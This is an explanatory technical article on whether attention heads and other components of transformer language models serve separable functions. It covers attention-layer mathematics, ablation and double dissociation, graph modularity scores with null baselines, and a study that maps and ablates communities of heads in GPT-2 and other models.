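# Measuring specialisation and modularity in neural networks: whether attention heads and other components serve separable functions

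## Multi-head attention and what counts as a separate function

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that do separate jobs. A part is specialised if it does one job more than it does others. Researchers study both properties most often in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, because its design already divides it into parts. Each of its attention layers contains many small parallel units called attention heads, and it might seem that every head has its own task. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. After inspecting a number of attention patterns, they reported in the same paper that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

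Much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, depends on some version of the claim that attention heads and other components serve separable functions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the hoped-for uses of this research, including editing a piece of knowledge, steering a model's behaviour and monitoring its internal states. Each of these uses targets particular parts of the network. If the same heads handle two functions, an edit aimed at one will damage the other, and a monitor attached to those heads will be triggered by both.

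### One attention layer, step by step

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which work on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

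Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, written as a row vector. A single head has three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which each shrink a vector from $d$ numbers to a much smaller number, $d_h$. $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position $j$ into a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. In GPT-style models, $j$ runs only over positions up to and including $i$, so no position draws on later text.

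The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The results are positive numbers that add up to one, the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 over three positions, for instance, give weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Meanwhile the third matrix produces a value for each position, $v_j = x_j W_V$. The head averages these values using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to $d$ numbers. Written out as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), one head computes

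$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

and the layer adds the outputs of all its $H$ heads to the stream:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}^{h}(x)_i$$

The heads of a layer do not interact while they compute, although the last step as Vaswani and colleagues wrote it makes them appear to mix. Their version joins the heads' averaged values end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above.

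The four matrices appear in the formula only as two products. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ determines the attention weights, and therefore which positions the head attends to. The product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ determines what the head copies from those positions and in which direction of the residual stream it writes the copy. Interpretability researchers call these the QK and OV circuits. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results. For example, multiplying $W_V$ on the right by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ on the left by its inverse leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

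To show that a head's QK and OV parts are separable, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. On the second run, the small attention-only models they studied compute a linear function from the input tokens to the scores for the next token. The separation also leads to predictable errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and of "keep … at bay". The QK part relates "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), and the OV part relates "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), but neither relates the current word to the next. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. The separation holds within one head, but in a deeper model,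 what an early head copies can change where a later head attends.

Each head is also narrow. The original transformer had a stream of 512 numbers and 8 heads of 64 each. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports that GPT-3 has a stream of 12,288 numbers and 96 heads per layer, so each head works with 128 numbers, about one per cent of the stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads this small can easily write into separate subspaces (sets of directions in the stream) without interfering with each other. This is possible within a layer, but the 96 heads of a single GPT-3 layer could already fill the stream, and the model has 96 layers, so not every head in the network can have its own separate subspace.

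### Why heads might specialise and why they need not

Each head has its own randomly initialised weights, so there is no reason for any two to end up alike. Heads are slightly less independent in some newer designs, such as the grouped-query attention used in Llama 3, where several heads share one set of key and value matrices and differ only in their queries and output blocks.

The softmax provides a better reason for using several heads. Each head has one set of attention weights per position, so a head that attends to two places can only return a blend of the information from both. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using several heads, which let the model attend to different subspaces at different positions, whereas "with a single attention head, averaging inhibits this". *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers a related argument about interference.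 When a model must represent many relations between items in a stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart, dividing the relations among many small heads reduces interference, until the heads become too small to represent anything well.

The part of the motive that concerns subspaces has less support. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) describes a direct test on trained models, which used a simple affine map to reconstruct a whole vector from the value vector that a single head had derived from it. The reconstruction recovered nearly all the information. In those models, which solved school-type mathematics problems, a head therefore had access to nearly everything encoded at the attended position. Any division of labour had to lie in where the heads attended and in how later layers used their output.

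Training does not require heads to divide the work, because the training loss, the error that training reduces, depends on a layer's heads only through their sum. Suppose two heads have identical attention weights, and one has the OV matrix $3M$ and the other $M$. Their combined contribution is $4M$, the same as that of two heads with $2M$ each, or of one with $4M$ and one with zero. The three layers compute the same function on every input, but removing the second head removes a quarter of the layer's output in the first case, half in the second and none in the third. Elhage and colleagues mention the extreme case as a hazard of reading weights, since a head may have a weight of zero for some job simply because another head already does it.

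How far trained networks use this freedom depends partly on how many heads they have. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses small attention models that learn several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, training gives each task its own pair, one head with a positive sign and one with a negative. With two tasks and only three heads, all three contribute to both tasks, and one of them has a negative sign for the first task and a positive sign for the second. Since the tasks are the same in both cases, a lack of clean specialisation can result from having too few heads, and does not by itself show that the tasks share a computation in any deeper sense.

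In language models, too, one function can be spread over several heads, and one head can serve several functions. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for the attention layers of two models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The substitute has thousands of tiny heads per layer, each restricted to writing in a single direction, and only a few are active at any one token. About 25% of these learned heads spanned several of the original heads. One of them, which handles repetitions of the word "you", is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer of Pythia. The paper also cites earlier work on successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also take part in forming acronyms, plain copying and comparing numbers. The 25% figure describes a learned imitation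 of the layers, so a substitute with other settings might give a different figure. The examples are still enough to rule out one function per head as a default assumption.

Heads compute independently, but their effects can still depend on each other. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, but the layers that read the stream are not linear, so the model's behaviour need not be a sum of head contributions. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a small example. In the second layer of a trained model, no head ever put full weight on the correct token, and the weights levelled off at around 0.8. Artificially sharpening one head's attention to correct this often made the model as a whole worse when all the heads were active.

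### Three claims in one word

When someone calls a network modular, they may mean any of three things.

People who call a network modular may be describing its wiring. A network is structurally modular if its components, treated as points in a graph with a connection strength for each pair, fall into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. A firm with two offices that seldom telephone each other is structurally modular, even if both offices do the same bookkeeping. We can't tell from the number of calls whether the offices do different work, or whether both depend on the few calls they make.

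Researchers who call a component specialised may also mean that it is selective, responding more to one task, type of input or token position than to others. Most claims about specialised heads rest on selectivity. Induction heads, for example, are named for their attention pattern, in which the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Selectivity describes when a component is active but does not show whether the network needs it. A head that responds only to closing brackets can be dispensable if other heads do the same, and every task may depend on a head that responds weakly to everything.

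Finally, two functions are functionally separate if we can disrupt either one without disrupting the other. Editing and monitoring need this property, and neither of the other two guarantees it.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have confused the finding that individual neurons are not specialised with the finding that the network's computation is not modular. If two functions occupy separate sets of neurons, rotating the network's activation space makes every neuron take part in both. A search for selective neurons then finds none, but the functions still occupy separate subspaces, and researchers can still remove either one alone. Whether a network is modular therefore depends on what counts as a module. Heads and neurons are convenient candidates because the architecture supplies them, but a subspace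 is also a legitimate one.

Hardly anyone claims that a group of attention heads is a module in the strong sense used by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts that Fodor required a mental module to be, among other things, innate, hard-wired, confined to one domain and closed to information from outside.

### Ablation and double dissociation

The direct way to test whether a network's components serve separate functions is ablation, which means removing a component and seeing what fails. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on a different input, and measures how much performance drops. The choice of replacement matters because later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training, in which case some of the drop comes from the unfamiliar value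 rather than from the loss of the component's function.

Neurologists have faced the same problem of inference for much longer, with lesions they did not choose. In *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar*, Jansari, Miller and colleagues (2015) describe a patient, DY, who had a haemorrhage at the back of the right side of his brain. He recognises objects very well but struggles to recognise faces. He once walked straight past his wife in the street, and he identified a photograph of his own neuropsychologist as the singer George Michael because of a goatee and a gold earring.

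The lesion may have damaged a general recognition system rather than one specific to faces. Faces all share the same basic features and may be harder to recognise than other objects, so partial damage to a general system would show up on faces first. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* argues that any single dissociation, where a lesion harms one function and spares another, may reflect only how demanding the two tasks are. Similarly, almost any crude damage to a language model will plausibly impair long multiplication before it impairs the closing of a quotation mark.

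A second patient, CK, weakens the explanation that faces are merely harder to recognise than objects, because he can identify faces but has great trouble with everyday objects. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs one function and spares another, while a different kind does the reverse. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea, and Saha and colleagues call it neuroscience's gold standard for modularity, with selectivity used as a stand-in in practice. For neural networks, they summarise the pattern in a single number, a double dissociation index.

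The two patients also show that a double dissociation does not identify the functions it separates. DY does as well as healthy people on upside-down faces, while CK does very badly on them. Upside-down faces are still faces, so the two men's impairments cannot be divided simply into faces and objects. Jansari and colleagues distinguish between recognising a thing by the arrangement of its parts, which DY can no longer do, and recognising it by the parts themselves, which he still can. Similarly, if ablating one group of attention heads harms "syntax" and ablating another harms "facts", those labels come from the test sets and may not describe the functions the heads serve.

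Another weakness is that whether an ability counts as "spared" depends on the test. DY scored just inside the normal range on a standard face-matching test, and only his slowness revealed the impairment. He took twelve minutes, laboriously comparing one feature after another. *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) discusses the same objection to a related double dissociation, between patients who lose face recognition and patients who lose reading. Critics have suggested that sensitive enough tests would find both deficits in all of these patients. In a language model, the probability given to the right answer can similarly reveal an impairment, because it can fall a long way before the answer itself changes.

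After a component is ablated, others may change their output in ways that compensate for the loss, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. A small drop in performance after ablation is therefore poor evidence that the component was doing nothing. Barez and colleagues list the effect among the reasons that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it causally, does not ensure control over the behaviour.

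### The null baseline

An older and more awkward objection came from people who worked with artificial networks. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a model with a single route and a single mechanism. The model has no separate parts to lose, yet it produces apparent double dissociations. Its performance varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the cases at the two ends look like patients with opposite impairments. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a recent theoretical paper, counts this among a substantial body of work in which double dissociations emerge from distributed systems without separable components.

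The objection is stronger for transformers than for clinical studies, because an experimenter can make as many lesions as they like. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs. Some pair will have effects on two tasks that point in opposite directions whether or not the model has any modules, and the best pair found comes from the tail of the distribution of effects across all pairs.

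The remedy is a null baseline, which is the score the same measure gives when the experimenter has destroyed the structure of interest or drawn the components at random. Each of the three senses of modularity needs one. For selectivity, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) labels a head only if its attention to some target, such as the previous token, is at least thirty times what a uniform spread over other positions would give. For weights, Elhage and colleagues tested whether heads copy tokens, meaning that attending to a token raises its probability. They examined the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit, which are positive where a combination of tokens raises its own probability. A random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In their one-layer model, the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were clearly skewed positive, far from this baseline,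 though they caution that a head with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some of the tokens it attends to.

For ablation, the baseline is the damage done by removing something else of the same size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph of the heads in a model, uses a clustering algorithm to find communities in it, and selects the community where induction heads concentrate. It then replaces the outputs of those heads with their averages and measures how much of the model's advantage on repeated random text disappears. In GPT-2 the full advantage is 12.40 nats, a unit of log-probability. One set of controls removes the same number of random heads, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the community. Without that matching, a community in an influential layer would look special because of its location alone. A second set draws only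 on heads outside the community and ignores layers. Each control figure is the median of only five random draws. Even if the community does more damage than all five, a group with nothing special about it would do so one time in six.

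## Measures taken from the weights

Examining a network's weights is the easiest way to look for modules, because it needs no test inputs or ablations. The researcher turns the network into a graph, with components as nodes and link strengths calculated from the weights, and looks for structural modularity. Showing that the groups of nodes also do different jobs requires a separate test, which few of these studies ran.

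### The modularity index Q

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the standard score for a division of a graph into groups, the modularity index Q. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside them by chance:

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right)$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the share of links with both ends in group $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of link ends that belong to nodes in group $i$. If link ends were paired at random, a link would have both ends in group $i$ with probability $a_i^2$.

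In a graph of two triangles joined by one link, six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, a share of about 0.86. The seven links have 14 ends, seven in each triangle, so each $a_i$ is 1/2 and the chance term is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50. Q is therefore about 0.36. Moving one of the two connecting nodes into the other triangle's group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in a single group lowers it to exactly 0. When links differ in strength, the formula uses total strength instead of the number of links.

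McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, show that a division into $k$ groups can never score above $1 - 1/k$. The maximum for two groups is therefore 0.5, so 0.36 is not as low as it may look. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong communities usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. In one of their tests, they divided a graph of friendships in a university karate club into two groups. The division had a Q of about 0.4 and, except for one member, matched how the club later split after a dispute over fees.

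Nobody knows the right groups in a neural network in advance, so researchers run a clustering algorithm that searches for a division with a high Q, and they report the best score it finds.

### Where Q misleads

A search for high Q also finds communities in graphs that have none. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a link. If we randomly divide a graph of 200 nodes and a link probability of 2% into seven equal groups, each group will have about 8 links inside it. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division typically has about 36 links inside each group. That division has a Q of about 0.49, in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan gave for strong communities.

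Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derived an estimate of the best Q in a random graph with $N$ nodes and link probability $p$:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

The product $pN$ is roughly the average number of links per node. For a large graph, the formula gives a Q of about 0.3 with ten links per node and about 0.1 with a hundred, so sparse graphs look modular even when they are random. The formula assumes five groups, which gives the highest score, although four groups score almost as high. McDiarmid and Skerman review a proof that the best Q is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of links per node, as the formula implies.

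Computing a null baseline for Q therefore requires repeating the search for the best division. The researcher rewires the graph at random while keeping each node's number of links, runs the same clustering algorithm on the rewired graph, and compares the best score from each graph. McDiarmid and Skerman warn that comparing the original graph's best division with random divisions of the same graph is likely to give a false positive, because random divisions score below zero on average in any graph.

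Maximising Q can also miss small communities. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that the highest-scoring division can merge plainly distinct groups if they are small compared with the whole graph. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the best division never splits an isolated piece that has fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ links, where $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph. Suppose our two triangles and their connecting link, seven links in all, are an isolated piece of a larger graph. Once the whole graph has 25 links, $\sqrt{2m}$ is about 7.07, and the best division puts both triangles in one community, although the triangles have not changed. Deleting the connecting link separates them again. A single link, which might be an error in the data, can therefore change the communities, even though it changes the best Q by less than $2/m$.

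Scores from graphs of different sizes are not comparable either. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) notes that, of two graphs with the same type of structure, the larger has the higher Q. For example, two separate triangles score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. A higher Q in a larger language model is therefore not evidence that the model is more modular.

### Clusters of neurons in image classifiers

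The first systematic studies of trained networks used image classifiers. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) extended 2020 work by Filan's group on networks with most of their weights deleted. They treated each neuron as a node and used the absolute value of the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers as the strength of the link between them. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, they used channels (whole maps of filter outputs) as nodes.

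Their score was the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group $X_i$, they divided the total strength of the links leaving the group, $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$, by the total strength of all links attached to its nodes, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, and added up the results:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. In the two triangles, one of the seven link ends in each group leads outside, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. A division into 12 equal groups that ignored the links would score about 11, because 11/12 of each group's link strength would lead outside. Their untrained fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

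Finding the lowest n-cut is impractical for large graphs, so they used an approximate method, spectral clustering. It calculates 12 eigenvectors of a matrix built from the link strengths, which gives each neuron 12 coordinates. Neurons with strong links to each other tend to get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups neurons that lie close together.

A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones may divide easily into clusters however its weights are arranged, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. If the real network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions, the arrangement of the weights must matter. This baseline is less strict than the one built into Q, because shuffling also evens out neurons' total connection strengths. A network could therefore have a lower n-cut than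 its shuffled versions partly because some of its neurons connect strongly to every neuron in the adjacent layers.

The results varied by dataset and by training method:

- **MNIST and Fashion-MNIST** (small images of handwritten digits and of clothing). Fully connected networks nearly always had a lower n-cut after training than before. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also helped them beat their shuffles. Penalties on large weights had the opposite effect. In small convolutional networks, pruning (deleting most of the weights) did not help them beat their shuffles.
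- **CIFAR-10** (small colour photographs). A larger convolutional network usually did no better than its shuffles unless its training combined dropout with pruning.
- **ImageNet** (a much larger photograph collection). Six networks that other researchers had trained were all more clusterable than their shuffles, and reliably more so than 99 out of 100 of them.

Some networks trained with one of the weight penalties had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks because the score did not reflect the structure of the main part of the network.

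They also tested whether clusters arise because different parts of a network compute different things. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one dataset both digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, a task where processing the two halves separately would help. Networks trained on the sums had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled versions, but no lower than those of networks trained on the matching digits. A version for convolutional networks, with the two images in separate colour channels, gave a modest difference in both the n-cuts and the gap from shuffled networks. These results fit the hypothesis, but an n-cut cannot show that one cluster processed the left digit and another the right.

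The weights alone do not show what such clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, measured each cluster's importance (how much the network's performance depends on it) and coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to the same features of the input). They found that clusters identified from the weights alone were important and coherent. This is evidence of local specialisation, but not of functional separation, because a cluster can be important to every task at once.

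### Links between attention heads

This method needs a fixed weight between each pair of nodes, but a transformer has no such weight between two attention heads. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 blog post about Meta's OPT models, explains that a graph of an attention layer has no natural size because the same weights process text of any length. How strongly one position affects another also depends on the text. A head in layer 2 can pass information straight to a head in layer 11 through the residual stream, but no single weight in the model represents that connection.

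We can calculate the connection, however. Let $W$ be the matrix through which the earlier head writes to the stream (its OV matrix), and $R$ the matrix through which the later head reads from it. With vectors written as columns, so that the matrix on the right acts first, the product $RW$ describes what can pass directly from one head to the other. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring the size of this product relative to the sizes of the two matrices. They called the result the composition score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends it to neurons and other components under the name of coupling coefficient:

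$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each pair of heads has three scores, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's keys, queries or values. $R$ is the later head's QK matrix or its transpose for keys and queries, and the later head's OV matrix for values.

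$C$ is easiest to understand through directions. A head writes more strongly in some directions of the stream than in others, and it also reads more strongly from some than from others. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's squared weight in its direction $\ell$, $p_k$ the share of the reader's squared weight in its direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

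Suppose a writer has 80% of its weight in one direction and a reader has 50% of its weight in the same direction. If all their other directions are perpendicular, $C^2$ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

The chance level of $C^2$ is its average when the two heads have random orientations, which is exactly $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. The squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so each averages $1/d$ if the direction is random. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it has the same average. In the smallest GPT-2 model, $d$ is 768, so the chance level is about 0.0013.

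A low $C$ does not always mean a weak connection. If one GPT-2 head writes to the same 64 directions that another reads from, with equal strength in each, $C^2$ is only 1/64, about 0.016. The score is high only when both heads concentrate on the same few directions.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) treats this emphasis on a few strong directions as a fault. It also reports that $C$ changes substantially after standard preprocessing that simplifies the weights. Its alternative, the Projection Kernel, compares only the 64-dimensional subspaces, without regard to how strongly a head uses each direction. The method finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those, and so on until it has 64 angles.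 The score is the sum of their squared cosines. If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 10. The chance level for GPT-2 is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

In a two-layer model, the Projection Kernel was high only for the two pairs that link a previous-token head to the strongest induction head, while $C$ was high for just one of these pairs and noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2, Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations between the two measures of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this fall comes from selection, which removes all the pairs that score low on both measures. The disagreement still matters because a graph of heads usually includes only the strongest pairs, and which pairs those are depends largely on the measure.

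Yamagiwa and colleagues also checked their measure, the Projection Kernel, on a known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name, and others steer the name movers away from the repeated one. The measure gave high scores to links between these two kinds of head. Its strongest links through the value channel were harder to interpret, and only one of them joined two heads of known function. A weakness of the measure is that a direction a head barely uses counts as much as its main one.

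Both measures describe connections that the weights allow, but they don't show whether a head sends anything useful along those connections when the model processes real text.

### The communication map of GPT-2

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (August 2026), Richard Zhe Wang used $C$ to search a whole model for communities. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three scores, for a total of 28,512.

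Training moves most of these scores far from chance. In the key channel, 55% of the scores were more than two standard deviations above the chance level and 34% were more than two below it, compared with 2% each in a randomly initialised model. A score below chance means the later head reads from directions unusually close to perpendicular to those the earlier head writes in. In the value channel, 65% of scores were below chance. Wang also followed these scores through the training of another model, Pythia-160m. The high scores appeared within the first thousand steps and most of the low ones later, so connections between heads seem to have formed before most of the separation between them.

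Nearly half of all scores in GPT-2 were significantly above chance, so linking every such pair of heads would produce a very dense graph. Wang instead compared each score with others from the same channel and the same distance between layers, and kept the 1,051 that stood out. Two heads were linked if at least one of their three scores was kept, and the strength of the link was the number kept. The main connected part of this graph contained 133 heads and 717 links.

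Wang divided the graph using the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between communities and merges communities as long as this raises Q. The algorithm produced five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

The Louvain algorithm's result depends on a random seed, so Wang ran it with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six, and Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. Wang compared the first division with each of the others using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.67. All five of the model's known induction heads were in the same community in every run.

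Wang's graph has about the same Q as a random graph of its size, so its Q is not evidence of modules. Wang did not report the Q of a rewired graph, but formulas for random graphs give an estimate. For 133 nodes and 717 links, Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives 0.28, with five as the best number of communities, and a formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives 0.27.

This comparison is approximate. The formulas ignore differences in link strength, which would probably raise the random score. They also assume that all nodes have similar numbers of links, but some heads in the first two layers link to many later heads. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* gives a formula in which an uneven distribution of links over nodes lowers the expected Q of a random graph. Clustering rewired copies of the head graph would measure the random score directly.

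The agreement between seeds is better evidence. A random graph tends to have many different divisions with nearly the same Q, so different seeds should disagree more on a random graph. But even a stable division could be too coarse. In a graph with 717 links, $\sqrt{2m}$ is about 38, and a circuit of six heads can have at most 15 links inside it. Maximising Q could easily merge a module of that size into a larger community.

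### Removing one community

The strongest evidence in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* comes from ablation. Removing the 30-head community that contains the five induction heads eliminated 94.7% of GPT-2's advantage on repeated random text. This advantage reflects in-context copying, because the model can predict random text only by copying it from its first occurrence. Removing each of five layer-matched random sets of heads eliminated a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

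The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community contains other heads that matter for copying. The graph identified these heads, most of which would be hard to find by ablating one head at a time. Removing the head that attends to the previous token and feeds the induction heads destroyed only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, probably because the previous-token head and the other 24 can each make up for the loss of the other.

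Wang repeated the experiment on five other models. The table gives the percentage of the copying advantage that each ablation destroyed. The random sets are new draws, so the figure for GPT-2 differs slightly from the one above. Values over 100% mean that the model predicted the repeated text worse than the original text.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random sets, matched by layer | Random sets from outside the community |
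|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The result is clearest in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium. In GPT-Neo, random ablations did nearly as much damage, and Wang does not count that model as support. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that half of the heads in the layer-matched random sets came from it, which makes the 90.5% hard to interpret. The random sets drawn from outside the community avoid this overlap but do not match the community's layers.

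Wang also tested the coupling coefficient on neurons in GPT-2. Removing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest coupling into the induction heads reduced the copying advantage by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%. The coefficient therefore identifies neurons that matter for copying, although their contribution is spread over hundreds of neurons.

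Wang removed only one of GPT-2's five communities and tested only one specific function, so none of these results is a double dissociation. The only other measurement was the loss on ordinary text. Removing the community raised it by 0.51 nats, so the damage was not limited to repeated random text. The community also includes two of the three main name-mover heads, so removing it might well impair the choice between "Mary" and "John" too.

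## Measures taken from activations and attention patterns

A model's weights show which connections between heads are possible. To find out which ones the model uses, researchers run it on text or images and record each head's attention weights $a_{ij}$ and the activations, which are the numbers that heads and neurons produce. These recordings are evidence of selectivity.

### Attention entropy

The simplest index measures how widely a head spreads its attention, regardless of where:

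$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

The entropy is zero when the head attends to a single position and $\log n$ when it spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions. $e^{H_i}$ is the number of evenly attended positions that would give the same entropy. Weights of 79%, 11% and 11%, for example, have an entropy of 0.67 nats, equivalent to about 1.9 evenly attended positions.

Low entropy is not enough to show that a head is specialised, because an idle head can have low entropy too. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions and has 144 heads. They found that many heads gave most of their attention to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. They suggested that heads do this when their own function does not apply. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one,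 so even an idle head must attend to something.

Entropy also depends on how many positions a head can attend to. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, measured it in vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Average entropy was 4.58 in a model whose heads could attend to the whole image and 2.48 in one that mostly confined them to windows of 64 tokens. The smaller window lowers the maximum possible entropy, so this gap is weak evidence about what the heads do. Across eight such models, the rank correlation between entropy and benchmark scores was 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

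### Attention to a chosen target

A more informative index asks whether a head attends to some target, such as the previous token or the subject of a verb. If $S_i$ is the set of target positions for position $i$ and the head can attend to $n$ positions, the selectivity relative to a uniform baseline is

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} a_{ij}}{|S_i| / n}$$

A score of 5 means the targets receive five times as much attention as they would if the head spread its attention evenly. The highest possible score increases with the length of the text. A head that gives all its attention to one target token scores 10 in a ten-token sentence and 100 in a hundred-token passage, so a fixed threshold is harder to reach in short texts.

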